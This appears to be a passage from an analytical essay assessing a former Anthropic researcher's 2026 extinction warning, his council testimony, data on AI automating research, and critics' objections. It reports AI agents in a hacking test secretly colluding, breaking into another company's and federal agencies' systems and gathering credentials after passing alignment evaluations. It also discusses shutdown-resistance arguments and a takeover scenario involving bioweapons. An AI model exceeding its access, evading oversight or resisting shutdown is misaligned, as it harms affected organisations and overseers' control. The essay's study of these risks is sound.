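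Goertzel also objects that Coxon presented himself as a programmer who became alarmed by his own work. None of the seven posts in the thread describes this. Coxon told interviewers that no single discovery had made him leave and that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. The story of a sudden change of mind comes more from how other people retold the resignation. Still, if he did receive the scholarship, he would have served his readers better by mentioning it.

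### Was he there long enough to know?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer objected that Coxon had been at Anthropic only for weeks. Tenbarge makes the same point, putting Coxon's stay at "about six weeks" or a few months at most. Coxon himself says he was there for four months, which is still a short time to judge a large company.

The objection is strongest against his claims about Anthropic. He could hardly have learned in four months how its leaders behave under pressure over several years, or whether its safety teams usually win arguments with its product teams. He spent only about a week of that time in a safety job. The summer of 2026 was also tense throughout the industry, and a newcomer can mistake an unusually tense period for a company's normal state.

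Coxon's short stay at Anthropic is a much weaker objection to his description of what staff believed. A few months of conversations are enough to learn that colleagues talk openly about extinction, and Hubinger and others at Anthropic soon confirmed that they do. The short stay also does not affect what Coxon learned about the speed of AI progress in three years of pretraining work, most of it at OpenAI.

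Coxon's short stay at Anthropic also makes his resignation less impressive, because someone who leaves after four months gives up less standing and fewer friendships than someone who leaves after ten years. But it is also why none of his shares had vested, so critics who stress how briefly he worked there unintentionally weaken the charge that he was trying to raise the company's share price.

### The messenger and the claim

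Motive and background affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose a researcher with no earlier fear of AI has a 10% chance of resigning and warning the public if conditions inside the companies are worse than outsiders know, and a 1% chance otherwise. The warning is ten times as likely if conditions are worse, so hearing it should multiply the listener's odds that they are worse by ten. A listener who thought this 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4) would move to about 71% (10 to 4).

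Now suppose the researcher already feared AI before taking the job, and would issue a warning 40% of the time in the bad case and 20% of the time in the other. The odds only double, from 1:4 to 2:4, and the listener ends at 33%. These percentages are invented, but they show that a warning is weaker evidence when it comes from someone who was likely to give one anyway, which is why Goertzel's account of Coxon's history matters even if Coxon is completely sincere.

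Doubts about Coxon's honesty and judgement matter only for claims that rest on his word, such as his reports that executives admit to more fear in private and that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes. His earlier beliefs, his short time at Anthropic and any false answer on Fox News are reasons to give those reports less weight. Readers can judge the premises of his argument that companies should not race without extraordinary confidence even if they know nothing about him. They can also check the Hugging Face incident without relying on him, because OpenAI and METR documented it before he resigned.

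The colleagues who supported Coxon fill only some of these gaps. Hubinger's reply helps answer the complaint about short tenure, but he works for Anthropic and has a stake in its success, so his reply does little to persuade anyone who suspects the whole company of marketing. paddo argues that when a chief executive agrees with the person who quit, "the disagreement was never about the facts". That goes too far, since Serazio would expect a chief executive with shares to sell to agree that his product is terrifyingly powerful. Coxon is a better witness than Amodei on that point because he lost his shares, although Amodei knows far more about Anthropic.

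Neither man's motives can establish how likely AI is to kill everyone. The methods for aligning a superintelligence would be no better or worse if DEY. had arranged every interview. Even if Coxon had acted alone and given up a fortune, he could still be mistaken about how soon such a system will arrive or what it would do.

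## How soon does Coxon expect the danger, and does the evidence agree?

In his interviews and testimony in September and October, Coxon put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at 10%, but he did not name a year in which he expected it to happen. Figures from the AI companies support his view that AI is taking over AI research and, less strongly, his view that this is speeding up progress. They provide much less evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence, or die if they did.

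### What he told interviewers

In the thread, Coxon predicted that "superhuman systems" would arrive soon, but he attributed the end-of-decade deadline for extinction to AI developers and did not forecast it himself.

The next day he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that present AI does not threaten civilisation, but that he was frightened by how fast it was improving itself. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarises the interview this way but also presents the end-of-decade deadline as Coxon's own belief about what could happen without regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, took the interview's message to be that humans might not be here in five years.

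Coxon gave his only estimate of the chance of extinction on 11 September. He put it at 10% over the next ten years if AI companies do not get things under control, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out* (2026). Evan Hubinger had published almost the same number two days earlier, so Coxon may have borrowed it.

Headlines made these claims sound more definite. TMZ introduced the 10% figure as revealing "how much time we have left", although the figure is a probability, not an amount of time. The title of a clip in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher* places the danger "in the immediate future".

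Coxon said less about how AI would kill people. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, he compared the development of AI to "Terminator" and other science fiction films. The comparison suggests machines turning on people but doesn't describe a mechanism that anyone could check.

### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon made his most formal statement on 5 October, to the New York City Council's Committee of the Whole, which includes all 51 members. It was the council's first such hearing since 2022. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Speaker Julie Menin chaired it with Council Member Carmen De La Rosa, and that the members were considering ten bills on AI. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* gives the official subject as "Examining the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence". The hearing lasted just over ten hours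 and had 106 speakers.

Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. Two other former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Alex Turner, testified remotely under subpoena. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract.

Coxon told the council that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this "could end in human extinction". He gave no date, but *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports two other remarks that bear on timing. Coxon said that his last work at Anthropic was an effort to "automate" himself, and that AI was nearly capable of it. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore".

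Menin then asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk, and none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

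Dwyer had a point, since a company that considers even a 1% risk unacceptable does not need a more exact figure to decide against training a dangerous model. But legislators have to choose between measures with different drawbacks, and a 20% risk would justify much more disruption than a 1% risk. Dwyer's standard is close to the "extraordinary confidence" Coxon demanded in his thread, but OpenAI and Coxon disagree about whether the company is meeting it.

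The city's Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most, and why. His office's statement, *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026), says legislators should probably aim for the level of regulation the answer revealed. The bills before the council included proposals to make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require third-party approval for AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and Menin said she planned to go to court over it.

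### Did his forecast change?

| Date (2026) | Where | Outcome | By when | How confident | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Thread | Superhuman AI systems | "Soon" | Stated as fact | Hacking; gaining power and resources |
| 8 September | Thread | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | Developers believe it "could" | Not given |
| 9 September | CNN | Humanity might be gone, in Marcus's paraphrase | Five years | "Might" | AI improving itself |
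| 11 September | TMZ | Human extinction | Ten years | 10%, if companies do not change course | Not given |
| 5 October | City Council | Humanity loses control of AI | No date | More likely than not | The companies' present path |
| 5 October | City Council | Human extinction | No date | "Could" | Loss of control |

Gioino describes the testimony as "doubling down" on the September warning. Coxon testified that losing control of AI was "more likely than not", which means over 50%, whereas he had told TMZ that the chance of extinction was 10%. The higher figure makes the testimony sound more alarming, but the two estimates are consistent because people could lose control of AI and survive.

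Together, the figures imply something about how deadly he thinks a loss of control would be. Suppose he meant both for the same ten years, and thinks extinction would come only through loss of control. Then:

P(extinction if control is lost) = P(extinction) / P(control is lost) < 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%

On that reading, he thinks people would probably survive the period even if they lost control. But he didn't give the council a time frame. If he puts the chance of losing control within ten years at 25%, with the rest of the risk coming later, the result doubles to 40%. Or he may expect people to lose control within ten years but die later.

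Coxon's emphasis moved from extinction to loss of control, and he stopped giving a date with his estimate, but his view of how dangerous AI was did not clearly change. These statements span less than a month, so they cannot show whether the stronger models and shorter forecasts of November changed his mind.

### Is AI taking over AI research?

For the danger to arrive as Coxon fears, AI must take over AI research, the research must speed up sharply and lead to superintelligence, and people must lose control of the superintelligence and die as a result. There is more evidence about the automation of research than about the other steps, because the companies measure it themselves.

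OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that AI agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

The doubling is impressive, but the tasks were ones that staff chose to delegate. As people learn what agents are good at, they may hand over more of that work, and the success rate will rise even if the agents do not improve. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks in March, the overall success rate is:

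0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 25% = 30.5%

If it makes up 40% in October, the rate is:

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%

Staff who trust the agents more may instead give them harder work, which would hide some of their progress. Repeating a fixed set of tasks on each new model would avoid both problems.

The tasks are also short. A research project may need dozens of them, and a mistake in one can ruin the next. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task would finish a project of ten consecutive tasks without help about 0.04% of the time. At 90% per task, it would finish about 35% of the time. In practice, people check the work and agents try again, so a 46% success rate is already useful to a researcher. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or roughly $600,000 over 250 working days. But agents that need this much checking are still far from replacing the research staff.

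In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate covers more than short tasks and comes closer to what Coxon meant by automating himself.

However, the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model may overrate work by models like itself, or mistake a confident plan for real leadership of a project. Outside researchers could test this by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing Claude's ratings. The figure also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how important that work is. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects while people still made the few decisions that determined most of the company's progress.

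It would also be a mistake to assume that growth will continue at the same rate. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is a doubling about every five and a half weeks. At that rate, Claude would have led all of Anthropic's research by the middle of November. Growth in a share has to slow as it approaches 100%, and the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate.

Coxon's claim about code has firmer support. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The filing does not settle whether staff check that code carefully enough, which was the more worrying part of his testimony.

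### Is research speeding up?

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole by much, because people still have to do the rest. Computer engineers call a version of this Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the time that a project used to need, and does that part instantly, the project goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 26%, the project finishes about 1.35 times as fast; at 90% it finishes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few per cent, which is why forecasters care so much about the step from a very good assistant to a full replacement.

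AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose researchers spend 60% of a project thinking and writing code, and 40% waiting for training runs to finish. Even if AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. AI might ease this limit by choosing better experiments or finding ways to train models with less computing power, but a company that multiplied its researchers without adding chips would not speed up its progress by the same factor.

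Anthropic's figures for code show the same gap between effort and results. In the third quarter of 2026, each of its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but nobody claims that its models are improving 45 times as fast.

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From September 2024 to September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch judged that this was above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it.

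Five points is a little over four months' progress at the old rate. If automated research had doubled the pace of progress, the best score should now rise by about 14 points every six months instead of seven. One record above the trend line could reflect a permanent acceleration, an unusually good model or a burst of spending. Several more releases would help to separate these explanations.

The index also doesn't show why models improve. Companies have been buying more chips, hiring more people and using more AI, and all three could raise scores. Benchmarks also measure work with a checkable answer better than they measure judgement about what to study, which AI would need to replace researchers completely.

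The evidence for acceleration is therefore suggestive. The cautious wording of Anthropic's August safety report is about as strong as the public figures allow.

### When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

The forecast closest to Coxon's view comes from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

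Kokotajlo defended a similar view later that month in a discussion with the AI researcher Ege Erdil. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that they disagreed most about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of self-improvement, and whether it would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. He expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

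| Who | Published (2026) | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
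| Ege Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median date of 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 24 November | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |

OpenAI has a target in the same range. It said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast because companies set ambitious goals partly to motivate staff and attract investors.

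Given these views, Coxon's use of "soon" was reasonable. Even Erdil, the most sceptical person in the table, gives a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every human expert within about two years. Patel's view is also notable because he sees clear limits in current AI. He says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He calls it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work.

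Still, the forecasts in the table are not all independent. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, testified beside Coxon and helped to write the *AI 2040* scenario that Coxon praised. If Coxon formed his expectations partly by reading Kokotajlo, their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. The forecasts can also change quickly. The AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier because of an estimate of one lab's acceleration, so evidence that the estimate was too high should move them later again.

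Erdil gives a 20% chance of a transformation before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. These answers are consistent if he thinks a fast takeoff is possible but that progress will more probably meet obstacles and take another decade or more. The median alone doesn't show the chance of an early transformation, which matters at least as much to someone planning for the risk.

To reach Coxon's 10%, someone who accepts Erdil's forecast must also think superintelligence is more dangerous than someone who expects it sooner would need to. A median of 2040 means that full automation has a less than 50% chance of arriving by September 2036, when Coxon's ten years end. If superintelligence needs full automation first, a person with Erdil's dates would need to think that superintelligence, if it arrived by September 2036, had more than a 20% chance of killing everyone by then. Someone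 who was 90% sure that superintelligence would arrive by then would need only about 11%.

### Fast progress does not show that people will lose control

Better benchmark scores are evidence that a powerful system may arrive sooner, but not direct evidence of what it would do. Suppose someone is unsure whether people will be able to control superintelligence, and thinks rapid progress is 80% likely either way. Seeing rapid progress should then not change their view of whether it can be controlled.

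Their estimate of the total risk could still rise. If they had put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 20% and now put it at 60%, the risk by 2030 triples. If they think the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone is one in a thousand, that risk rises from 0.02% to 0.06%, while at one in four it rises from 5% to 15%. Two people who hold these different views would still differ by a factor of 250 after seeing the same measurements.

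The speed of AI development affects control indirectly. Researchers with two years to solve alignment have a worse chance than researchers with twenty, and staff who ship AI-written code faster than they can read it may miss signs of trouble. This is the best argument linking Coxon's evidence about research to his fear. But it depends on alignment research falling behind, and AI could speed up that research too. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic do not show whether alignment research or other AI work gains more.

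Direct evidence about control has to come from how AI systems behave. Kokotajlo told the council that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" before they secretly worked together. He said alignment was more like psychology than engineering, because companies train these systems rather than design them part by part. He worried that a company might think it had solved the problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

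That is a more useful warning than a high capability score, because it concerns the tests companies rely on. If agents pass an evaluation and then attack another company, passing it is weak evidence that the next model is safe. OpenAI disclosed six further instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour in mid-September, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) notes that agents had also broken into the systems of several US federal agencies.

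These incidents show that companies sometimes lose control of agents for hours or days. For the loss of control to be permanent, the AI would also have to keep its access after people noticed, resist attempts to shut it down and secure the computers and electricity it needed. People found and stopped the Hugging Face agents. Future agents could be much harder to stop, but that is a forecast about systems nobody has yet tested. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", while Coxon thought loss of control more likely than not. Both are well-informed judgements, and the council cannot use measurements of research productivity to determine which is closer to the truth.

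Marcus similarly thinks that some of Coxon's claims are true and others speculative, and that Coxon has the expertise to address only some of them.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how future AI systems would treat people if the systems greatly exceeded humans in number and mental power, and about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem "pretty nice". Good behaviour today is some reason for hope, since developers might be able to preserve it in stronger models. But today's models depend on people for their computers and can be switched off, so their behaviour is limited evidence of what a system would do once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

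## What do critics say against the extinction claim?

Critics of the extinction claim disagree widely with one another, so a good reply to one may not answer another. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds most extinction scenarios absurd. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AI to kill people, but not everyone and not soon. Others accept that the danger may be real but object to the percentages, the people quoting them or the lack of a plan.

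### No one has shown how everyone would die

Marcus defended Coxon against false claims about his career and thought the thread was useful evidence of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But he argues that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone explain this well, and that Coxon hasn't either. He adds that people who fear extinction know little about war, even though they are imagining one between humans and machines.

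In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Nathan Hamiel (2026) tells readers that whenever someone predicts extinction, they should ask how it would happen. The usual answer, he writes, is that a powerful enough AI will "figure it out", which he calls "magic, not technology".

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. A virus that killed 99.99% of the world's population of about 8.2 billion would leave 820,000 people alive. Hamiel cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers examined routes to extinction including nuclear war and engineered diseases. They could not show that AI would definitely create an extinction threat in any of their scenarios, but they could not rule it out. Hamiel attributes the second finding to a general reluctance to call any disaster impossible. RAND's findings support calling the extinction claim unproven,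 a weaker judgment than Hamiel's "preposterous".

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a route to extinction in detail, in an ending that Pinker quotes at length. In mid-2030, an AI that has already covered prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. Once they have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

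This scenario answers Hamiel's question and also accounts for the survivors. But the decisive events come before the attack, when people let AI build and run the factories, the power supply and the drones. They do so because the AI seems aligned and has cured most diseases and ended poverty. Whether the ending is plausible therefore depends mainly on whether people would hand over that much control, and whether they could take it back.

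Bryan Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, doubts that AI could cause human extinction. He builds computers for a living, and argues that engineering takes more than intelligence because engineers have to act in the physical world and reason about it. He writes that robots cannot do this today and that AI has only as much physical power as people allow it.

The statement about robots is already becoming outdated. In November, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Packing parts is far simpler than building a power station, but this progress makes the current limits of robots a poor permanent safeguard. Cantrill's point about permission is stronger, although people can give permission by accident, as when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's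 servers without anyone at OpenAI deciding to let them in.

Some people who expect extinction say they don't need to describe how it would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known book making the case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare the problem to playing a strong chess program, where a weak player can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. The comparison is fair about prediction, but chess players start with equal pieces. Even the best program would lose to a competent player if it started without its queen and both rooks, and an AI plotting against humanity would start with no army and no factories. Marcus, who reviewed the book, was unconvinced by its account of how AI would kill everyone, though he thought the book was a useful call to take AI risk seriously.

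The events of 2026 bear on only part of the extinction scenario. In *Big AI to humanity*, Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer suing several AI companies, discusses a newspaper article that imagined rogue AIs hacking out of their container and designing a supervirus. He calls the hacking plausible and notes that it is already happening, but thinks such science fiction scenarios do nothing to guide realistic policy.

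This objection is strongest against the claim that everyone would die. It is a weak reason to ignore the danger, since a virus that left 820,000 survivors would still be by far the worst event in history. Marcus does not treat it as a reason to relax. On 5 October he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

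### Would an intelligent machine want power?

Pinker has argued since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motive. He defines intelligence as the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and says a system can have it without any particular goal. In his view, evolution made humans both clever and domineering, but engineers have no reason to make AI domineering. In a 2022 debate he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", a line that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*.

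People who fear extinction agree with much of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But people who fear extinction add a second idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

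A small calculation shows the logic. Suppose that switching a system off leads to one outcome, and that leaving it on lets it choose among *n* others. If its goal ranks all the outcomes in random order, the chance that it does better by staying on is:

*n* / (*n* + 1)

With nine other outcomes, the chance is 90%. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and his colleagues, proved a more general result along these lines. Turner later testified to the New York City Council.

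However, developers train systems to accept correction rather than picking their goals at random. If that training worked perfectly, a system would rank being switched off above every other option whenever a person asked for it. The calculation shows why a badly trained system might resist people, but not how often training goes wrong.

*The Problem* (2025), by Rob Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI, tries to fill this gap. It argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, because doing long, difficult tasks means steering persistently towards a result. It also argues that current training methods would very probably give it the wrong goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly.

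The Hugging Face agents showed the persistence that Bensinger and colleagues describe, and some collected credentials, as instrumental convergence would predict. But hackers also collect credentials, and these agents were taking a hacking test, so they may have been applying a skill they had learned. They did harm without showing any lust for domination. Pinker's argument is a good reply to fears of an AI that wants to dominate people, but a weaker reply to fears of one that treats people as an obstacle.

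### The argument between Pinker and Alexander

In a September post on X, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) replied that such debates reward clever insults and reveal more about the audience than about the truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

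He also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through people to superintelligence. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Its knowledge of the world is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

On 6 October, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that his case needs only an everyday sense of "intelligence". He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below human ability. He also points out that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special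 training in those skills.

Alexander then turned to Pinker's record. In 2022, the best models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger models would not fix this. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

That record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be unable to do. It does not refute his point about experiments, because even a very intelligent system would have to wait to see whether a new virus worked in a living body. The wait would slow an AI trying to invent a new weapon, but would matter less if the AI could steal or adapt an existing one.

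By late November, Pinker and Alexander disagreed less. In the satirical summary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) notes that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. One remaining dispute is about AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply. Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of the supply. The dependence would protect people for as long as they ran the power stations and were willing to switch them off.

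### Can these companies build superintelligence?

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. If one is possible, he thinks it is many technical innovations away and will require much more than larger language models. He calls recursive self-improvement an old idea that lets companies skip the technical details, and Hamiel wrote in September that there was no evidence for it.

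Hamiel's statement is now too strong. AI is doing a growing share of the companies' research, according to their own figures, although nobody has shown that the process can speed itself up without people.

Good evidence also supports Newport. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes CRUX, a project in which AI agents attempt open-ended research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on tasks that require judgement about what is worth doing. Proving a mathematical theorem is the first kind of task, and running a research programme is mostly the second.

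Newport may therefore be right that an important ability is missing, but he gives no reason to expect it to stay missing for decades. Nor does he offer his argument as reassurance, since he expects companies that believe in superintelligence to take reckless risks whether or not they can build it, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they cause.

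### Is "AI" too vague a hazard?

Sebastian Benthall starts from a formula that people use to assess floods and other disasters:

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*

Here *R* is the risk, *H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable that is to the hazard. The exposure is clear, since extinction would end every human life from now until the Sun burns out. Benthall complains that people who warn of extinction name "AI" as the hazard without explaining the vulnerability. If an AI designed a virus or launched nuclear weapons, the direct hazard would be the virus or the weapons. He finds it strange that the warnings create alarm about AI and not about weak disease research or the lack of nuclear disarmament.

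He adds that if such a virus is possible, someone might later make it without AI. He therefore argues that governments should strengthen public health and make people liable for creating dangerous viruses, whatever tools they use.

An invented example shows how far this argument goes. Suppose the chance that someone releases a catastrophic virus is 0.1% a year without AI and 1% a year with it. Over ten years, the risk is:

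- without AI: 1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1.0%
- with AI: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

If better defences stopped half of these outbreaks, the risk with AI would fall to about 4.9%, and the risk without it to 0.5%. Benthall is right that the defences are worth having either way. But keeping AI from helping to make viruses would reduce the risk even more in this example, so AI is a sensible target too. Delaying the virus also helps. If new vaccines take eight years to develop, they would be ready for a virus that arrives in year nine but not for one that arrives in year two.

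The formula works less well if an AI acts for itself. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Benthall replies that people would still need to know where both humanity and the AI are vulnerable. The AI would depend on energy and components that people could sabotage, and someone would have to pay its running costs. He wants social scientists to study these vulnerabilities, because he thinks researchers who test language models have no special knowledge of them.

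In his first essay on the resignation, Newport tries to name the hazard more exactly. He thinks the danger comes from agents built on large language models (LLMs) when those agents:

- have powerful hacking tools;
- use a model with its safeguards removed;
- face few limits on what they may do;
- run for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision.

Millions of programmers use ordinary coding agents without such trouble. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incidents. He concludes that the companies should stop developing the dangerous kind, and that this would have almost no effect on their expected revenue.

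This describes the agents in the Hugging Face attack well, but it would be hard to turn into a rule. Benthall asks how long the period and how dangerous the tool would have to be to count. The claim about revenue is also doubtful, because many business customers want to buy agents that can work for hours without supervision. Companies also have a reason to test hacking ability with the safeguards off, since they might otherwise learn from criminals what a model can do. And the cases Anthropic disclosed in October came from its internal use of Claude as well as from tests, which suggests that problems also occur outside hacking exercises.

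The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Researchers coined it for a grant proposal, and it now covers chess programs, protein prediction and chatbots. This criticism of the label is fair, but Coxon's warning still makes sense if "AI" is replaced with "agents built on large language models", and is then easier to judge.

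### Do the percentages mean anything?

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall writes that AI researchers are putting probabilities on things for which they have "no ability or framework". He compares this to venture capitalists funding ten implausible companies in case one succeeds. Robbins reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 25–30%, and quotes Pinker's reply that such numbers are "moods with decimal points".

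Forecasters usually earn trust through their track record. If events to which someone gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, that person's next 10% forecast deserves some trust. Nobody can build a track record on human extinction, but researchers can build one on related questions, such as when AI will first do a particular job or whether a new model will break out of a test. That would help readers judge the early steps of the extinction argument, but would help much less with the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

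People who call extinction preposterous have the same problem, because they are in effect giving it a probability close to zero, also with no record to support it. Marshall does not dismiss the warning. He thinks critics on the left are too quick to treat it as industry propaganda, and points out that AI systems often do things their developers did not intend.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that there is no standard argument for critics to answer and no single text that unites people who work on AI safety. They also doubt that any evidence could disprove the extinction claim. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the dispute. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence, since an argument can be sound before anyone has tested its conclusion.

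Parts of the extinction argument can be tested now. If several more generations of agents became more capable and worked with less supervision, yet never took access they did not need, that would be evidence against instrumental convergence. The charge of untestability is most damaging to stories like *AI 2027*, in which the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, because anyone who believes such a story can explain away any amount of good behaviour. Better methods for inspecting a model's internal workings would help, because they could distinguish a friendly system from one that is behaving well only until it can win.

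### Does the story hide present harms?

Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks arguing about the numbers concedes too much. In his view, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists, he says, then assume the people who make the technology know best. He complains that when Hinton told BBC *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god."

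Ball is right that skill in training neural networks is not expertise in disease, war or politics. Marcus, Marshall and Cantrill make similar points. This argument weakens the industry's authority, but it doesn't show that the extinction claim is false, and the critics are not experts in all those subjects either. Not all of the industry promotes talk of doom. Tyler Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting attacks on people who warn about AI.

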